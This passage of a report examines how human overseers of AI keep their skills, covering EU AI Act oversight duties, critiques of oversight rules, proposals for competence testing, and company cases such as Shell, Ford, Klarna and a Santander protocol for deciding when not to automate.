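The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that design high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring.

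Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes noticing anomalies, interpreting the output, and overriding or stopping the system when necessary. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although awareness doesn't reliably prevent it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects well against one careless reviewer, but less well if both reviewers have lost the same skill.

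Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent while an automated component is unavailable.

A bank might put an experienced loan officer in charge of its credit-scoring system, with the competence, training and authority to overrule it. Five years later, she may have reviewed 50,000 of its recommendations without assessing a single application from scratch. A regulator could argue that "necessary competence" means current competence, so the bank is in breach if she has lost hers. But neither article sets a test for this loss or a minimum amount of practice to make it less likely.

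Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do with little regard for whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The loan officer, for example, may be able to assess one application properly but not 50 in a morning.

The Act's oversight duties are still untested. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but its 2026 amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Regulators therefore have time to say what evidence of competence they will accept.

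### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

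If he is right, an oversight rule is worse than no rule, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency may then deploy a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This process suits a welfare office better than a private software company, which has no electorate to consult, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from a company.

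Green's claim about people's abilities is a little too strong. In the experiments with planted errors, people missed many of the AI's mistakes but caught some. Whether they catch enough depends on the task, which is a good reason to require evidence for each use, as he proposes.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that somebody has to be responsible. Without such a rule, an employee who sees that the system is wrong may have no authority to stop it, and a regulator investigating an accident may find that checking the system was nobody's job. Responsibility can also make people more careful, according to research that Raisch and Krakowski cite. But, as Green complains, making someone responsible for errors she can no longer detect mainly gives the company someone to blame.

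The better reply is that regulators can make oversight testable. Under the nuclear rules, an operator is already responsible for what happens on her shift and must show every year that she can do the job. Green should have little objection to such a test, because he wants evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. It is harder to agree on what to do when people fail. The obvious response is more training, but if they keep failing, Green's argument implies that the organisation should not rely on their oversight to justify using the system.

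### What a rule would have to measure

A rule meant to secure unaided performance would first have to specify the errors that people must be able to catch. Requiring enough reviewers is not sufficient, as Gan and Gan show with records from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reviewers more than doubled while submissions rose by about 60%. But the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 32%, so each handled about 14 submissions instead of 12.

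People would then have to find those errors in unfamiliar cases with the AI switched off, as in the detection tests that Gan and Gan propose. The aviation audit shows why the rule has to require switching it off, since people who are allowed to use automation during a test probably will.

How often to test depends on how fast the skill fades. If it halves every six months without practice, a reviewer who passes an annual test could have only a quarter of her skill left by the next one. If it halves every 2.3 years, she would still have about three-quarters. The pass mark also has to be high enough to allow for further loss before retraining takes effect. The texts of the US rules don't link their intervals to any measured rate of skill loss, and a regulator writing rules for AI oversight would have little data to work from.

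A test of this kind would let companies choose how to keep people in practice. They might reserve some routine work for them or use simulations. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught certain skills better than traditional clinical training, though simulations may not reproduce the full range of cases people meet at work.

Practice requirements would still be useful where tests are impractical. A small firm may not have enough realistic cases with known answers to tell a good reviewer from a poor one, but it can easily record how many cases each reviewer judged without AI, and an inspector can quickly check that number. Firms could fill the quota with easy cases, just as a reactor operator can fill hers with quiet shifts, so the rule would need to specify which kinds of case count.

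## Case reports of what companies have tried

Most employers face no rule like the ones for pilots and reactor operators, so they decide for themselves how to keep staff able to do the work. Some have set aside time for work without AI or made junior staff analyse a problem before asking AI about it. A few relied on AI too heavily and then hired people again. Most accounts of these efforts come from executives or consultants who advise them. None compares staff's unaided performance with and without these practices, so the accounts are better evidence of what companies can do than of what works.

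### Pledges to augment people

Raisch and Krakowski recount that three large companies publicly promised augmentation while business books were recommending it. In 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would "build intelligence that augments human abilities and experiences". In 2017 IBM said the purpose of its AI was "to augment human intelligence". Deutsche Telekom wrote in its 2018 guidelines that AI should extend and complement human abilities, not lessen or restrict them.

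These promises are hard to break because none of them commits the company to a number of jobs, names a task that people will keep doing, or mentions keeping staff able to work without AI.

*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) lists Microsoft among the companies that announced AI-related job cuts in 2026. The list includes both companies that considered the jobs redundant and companies that wanted to free up money for AI, so it doesn't show that AI replaced anyone at Microsoft.

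At IBM, an AI agent answers 94% of staff queries to human resources while the company triples its graduate hiring, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). Answering a query without a person is automation, even if IBM's principles describe it differently. But the graduate hiring could do more than the pledge did to supply future overseers, provided the graduates get work they can learn from.

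Deutsche Telekom's customer-service subsidiary introduced a desktop assistant for its agents. This fits the company's guidelines, but the company could still decide later to employ fewer agents, since each one could handle more calls.

### Practices meant to keep people skilled

Two articles from consultancies describe most of the practices in the table: one by Goel and colleagues for Boston Consulting Group, and McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI*. Both firms advise companies on such practices, so they probably hear more about schemes their clients are proud of than about other schemes.

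| Organisation | Practice | Stage | Result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Junior staff do their own analysis before using AI | Adopted | Better questions, clearer reasoning and faster progress towards independent work, without figures |
| A property firm | Juniors assess a market themselves, then compare their work with AI's | Adopted | None measured |
| An Indian bank | A session without AI every month | Adopted | None |
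| A US telecommunications company | A three-day hackathon without AI every year | Being introduced | None |
| Bank of America | Simulations and redesigned junior jobs | Adopted | None |
| CNIL, France's data protection authority | Managers assess how well staff challenge AI's output | Adopted | More accountability, without figures |
| Two engineering leaders at Microsoft | Seniors supervise small groups of juniors as they use AI | Proposed | None |

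Nothing in the table counts as an evaluated practice. Shell comes closest, but its early results have no comparison group.

The Indian bank holds its session on the first Friday of each month in all its business and support functions. Staff discuss case studies, work on design problems, review how their team is doing and hear briefings on their sector. Even a full-day session would take up less than 5% of working time. A loan officer might also spend it discussing strategy without assessing any loans, so it may not help much with the skill she needs to check an AI's credit decisions.

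The telecommunications company's hackathon is closer to real work, because teams have to build a prototype that runs. But building something small from scratch is quite different from finding a fault in a large system that AI agents have been changing for a year. A company worried about oversight could have engineers spend one of the three days diagnosing old faults in their own product.

### Shell's rule and the "answer key"

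Early-career staff at Shell must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before they use AI to refine it. Shell also expects peer review of important work and requires staff at all levels to challenge AI's output before approving it.

The rule has some experimental support, since people in several trials did better when they thought about a task before consulting AI. Shell's most interesting result is the faster progress towards independent work, but "independent" could mean without AI or just without a supervisor. Shell could find out by having juniors solve an unfamiliar problem without AI, and comparing those who had followed the rule with those in teams that had not yet adopted it.

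The property firm had an AI agent that wrote more thorough market assessments than a junior could. The firm still sent juniors out to walk the neighbourhoods, study the geography and traffic, and form their own view, which they then compared with the agent's. A junior who visits a neighbourhood, rather than analysing the same documents as the agent, may notice something its assessment missed, so she can correct the assessment as well as learn from it.

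McKinsey describes an "answer-key model" in which the employee tries first, the AI grades the attempt and a manager discusses the differences. It cites an experiment in which first-year medical students practised this way for five days. They then did better on the diagnoses they had practised than second-year students did, and were still ahead two weeks later.

McKinsey also suggests measuring the employee's judgement by tracking the gap between her answers and the AI's. That would be a poor test of whether she can oversee the AI, because the gap closes whether she learns to judge well or learns to make the AI's mistakes. To test her oversight, a company would need some cases where it knows the right answer and the AI gets it wrong.

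### Delaying or widening access to AI

An employer can also require people to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to AI, or widen their access in stages. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists both among the ways institutions keep people involved, but it names only one employer, Shell, and for a different practice, its rule on framing problems first.

Requiring beginners to handle a minimum number of cases without AI would protect them from never-skilling, or failing to learn the skill in the first place. A test would do this more directly, because some people need 50 cases to learn what others learn in 20. Neither would prevent deskilling, or losing the skill later. A radiologist who reads 500 scans alone in her first year and then relies on AI for ten years may have lost the skill even though she met the requirement.

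Bank of America gives interns AI training for their line of business from the first day, then uses simulations to provide experience that juniors used to get from routine work. Josh Bronstein, its head of global talent, told McKinsey that the bank has to provide this experience quickly so that juniors develop the judgement they would otherwise have gained in their first year or two.

Banks are well suited to training simulations because they have records of past decisions and how they turned out. A bank could, for example, ask a trainee to judge old loan applications without telling her which borrowers defaulted. Bank of America kept its 2026 intake of summer interns and campus recruits at nearly 4,000, the same as the year before, so it isn't using simulations as a reason to take on fewer people. But it has given no evidence that the simulations build judgement as well as the old work did.

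None of these accounts describes a company that rotates experienced staff through unaided work, the closest equivalent to the period of hands-on control that Bainbridge wanted in every shift. Some companies are instead broadening junior jobs, for example by combining sales, marketing and commercial work in one role. This may help juniors understand how the business fits together, but it leaves them less time to practise each part.

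### Who signs off AI's work

A company can require a person to approve what AI produces, as Google does with AI-written code. A stricter rule is to require a senior person's approval. This makes some sense, because in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than less experienced radiologists did.

At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, each developer was merging about 44 changes a month by April 2026. If one developer in four were senior and the senior developers had to approve every change, each of them would have about 177 changes to read a month, or eight every working day, on top of their own work. They would probably start skimming. A rule that covered only risky changes, such as those to payments or security, would be easier to follow.

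Sign-off also teaches juniors little if all they see is an approval. Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, engineering leaders at Microsoft, propose borrowing the role of the preceptor from medicine, where a new nurse or doctor practises under a designated senior before working alone. A senior engineer would use AI tools alongside a few juniors and watch what they accept, reject and misjudge. Watching them matters because a senior who sees only the finished code can't tell whether the junior understood it. Russinovich and Hanselman admit that juniors reduce a team's capacity at first, but want companies to hire them anyway.

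Managers at CNIL assess employees partly on whether they can challenge AI's answers as well as use them. Employees may object to good answers to look critical, so a manager would need to know how often the objections were right. Salesforce, a business software company, found that introducing new assessment criteria alongside new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance. It kept its usual review schedule and changed what it rewarded instead.

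Some organisations also run AI failure drills, putting made-up facts and strange answers into training modules to see how staff react. These drills resemble the tests with planted errors that Gan and Gan propose, but they are easier because people on a course about AI mistakes expect to find some.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, Bussewitz reports. This took about three years, and many of the engineers were former employees, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Some of the 350 were promoted rather than hired, so retellings in which Ford dismissed 350 engineers and then took them back are too simple.

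Ford lacked expertise. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Requirements describe what a part should do, but the veterans' job was to work out, before a part reached the factory floor, how it might fail. That probably depended on having seen many parts fail.

Ford reports better results than any other company here. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranties and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Illingworth reports that Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality for the first time in sixteen years. But Ford kept using AI and gives it part of the credit, and the company has no comparison that would separate the engineers' contribution from the AI's.

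Ford could do this because people who had learned the work before AI were still available. Bainbridge expected this advantage to last only one generation.

### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company reversing course, but its chatbot still does most of the work it was meant to do. In February 2024, the company said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Klarna outsources customer service (Fortune, 2024), so many of those agents would have worked for contractors. Klarna also stopped hiring, and its own staff fell by 22% to 3,500 in about a year, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024).

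McKay reports in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged in May 2025 that automation had gone too far and harmed service quality. According to Fortune (2025), one outside user had found that the chatbot didn't make things up, but that it recited the company's documents and soon passed him to a person. Customers whose problems aren't covered in the documents therefore still depend on skilled staff.

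Klarna's return to people began with two freelance agents. The company planned to expand the scheme and eventually replace its outsourced agents with remote workers who choose their own hours. Siemiatkowski didn't consider this a major change, and he still expected staff numbers to fall from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*.

By early 2026, Klarna said its chatbot did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* by Sacra, an investor-research site. The figure is Klarna's own, and it measures volume better than quality, which was what had failed. Even so, the chatbot seems to have largely replaced human agents, with people added for the cases and customers it served badly.

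IBM's human-resources agent is a simpler case of successful replacement, at least for the 94% of queries it answers. Neither IBM nor Klarna has shown what would happen if its system failed for a day. Klarna could probably find temporary staff, because many people know how to answer customers. IBM's remaining staff presumably see mostly difficult queries, so they may be slow at the routine ones that would suddenly reach them.

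### How often companies change their minds

Bussewitz thinks it is hard to know how common these reversals are, and the surveys don't help much. SHL, which sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 working adults in the United States and Britain. According to SmarterArticles, 19.1% of the American respondents had been replaced by AI and later asked to return. Applied to all American workers, that would be about 30 million people, whereas Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI-related job cuts in the tens of thousands. The headline of Hong's (2026) report in *AI rebounding* gives nearly 20% as the share of replaced workers whom employers asked back, which is a different and more believable claim.

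Employers told the recruitment firm Robert Half that they had refilled such jobs because the work needed human oversight, quality control or skill with relationships. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has reason to publicise this, but the explanation fits what happened at Ford and Klarna.

*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects companies to reverse half of those cuts quietly, offshore or at lower pay. Hiring offshore would solve a shortage of capacity, but it would do less to replace lost expertise, because a new hire in another country doesn't know why the old team handled a certain client differently.

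Former employees may also refuse to return or ask for better terms. In SHL's survey, 51% of those whom an employer had asked to return wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% would not return on any terms. A company that plans to rehire its experts if AI fails should not count on getting them back at their old salaries.

### What Anthropic has said about its own engineers

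In December 2025, Anthropic described the "paradox of supervision" among its engineers and some steps it was taking. It was discussing with staff and leaders how teams should work together, how to support professional development, and what good practice with AI looks like. It was also extending the research to employees other than engineers, helping CodePath, an education organisation, adapt computer-science courses, and considering new ways for people to retrain or change roles within the company.

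These were mostly subjects for discussion, and none would have required an engineer to write or review code unaided. Some engineers had already gone further on their own initiative, occasionally solving problems by hand that they knew Claude could solve. This is sensible, but the engineers who most need the practice may be the least likely to do it.

Anthropic expected to share more concrete plans in 2026. Its research that year included Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which measured the harm to learning but didn't change how Anthropic's engineers work. According to The Decoder, co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people than before because the "returns on intuition" had grown.

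Hiring experienced people is a quick way to get good reviewers, but it leaves other employers to train new ones. The Decoder's headline goes further than Clark's words, since hiring more seniors doesn't by itself mean Anthropic has stopped hiring juniors.

The company's junior staff may also be getting less mentoring. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but admitted that Claude answered them better and that the juniors learned faster. A company that wanted to preserve mentoring would need to give juniors a reason to talk to senior colleagues other than getting answers.

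### A protocol for deciding when not to automate

A company can avoid some of these problems by estimating the cost of losing people before it automates their work. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, propose a way to do this in *When Not to Automate*. Their settings are not official bank policy.

One of their examples is incident triage, which means working out how serious a software failure is and who should deal with it. Automating this would halve the cost of each case. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore favour automation, but the protocol adds four costs:

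- losing knowledge that staff have but can't fully write down
- losing a fallback for when automated systems fail together
- having to bring people back if a regulator later requires it
- losing the trust of customers or staff

Each drawback of automating a task gets a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more rules out full automation. The company checks the drawbacks in order and stops at the first one that reaches 0.70. Triage scores only 0.08 for unwritten knowledge but at least 0.70 for the loss of a fallback, which rules out fully automating it.

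| Part of the fallback score | Situation | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | No manual backup, and the company can tolerate only an hour of downtime | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Unfamiliar threats | Implied by the published total | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Dependence | Five automated systems rely on the role | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | | 0.82 |

The decision is to keep people in the role, record why, and review the decision every year. The same protocol would automate invoice data entry, have AI assist people who coach managers, and keep senior engineers in charge of reviewing software designs.

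Triage looks like the right kind of job to protect from automation, because people would need to do it just when other systems were failing. Having staff do all the triage also keeps them in practice, whereas a backup team that never did any would be out of practice.

However, the formula seems to score threat detection backwards, because a role gets a higher risk score if the people in it do not detect new kinds of threat. Suppose a triage team detects none and escalates 5% of incidents, which would produce the 0.82 in the table. If the same team were good at detecting new threats, its score would fall to about 0.65. It would then pass the check that had protected it, and so be easier to automate despite being more useful.

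The protocol also relies too heavily on supervision. If the regulatory score is too high, AI does the work while a person supervises, the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. In another example, a company automates four of the five steps in granting a loan, and a person supervises the AI in the fifth because a regulator requires it. That person's presence cancels a warning about excessive automation, although the protocol doesn't test whether she could still assess a loan herself.

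Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The lab's own experts chose the weights and thresholds, the roles are simplified examples, and two analysts might score the same job differently. A company that wanted to automate triage could raise the threshold above 0.82, although the protocol requires someone to approve and sign such a change. The researchers have begun to compare the protocol's decisions with the outcomes of real automation decisions, but have no results yet.
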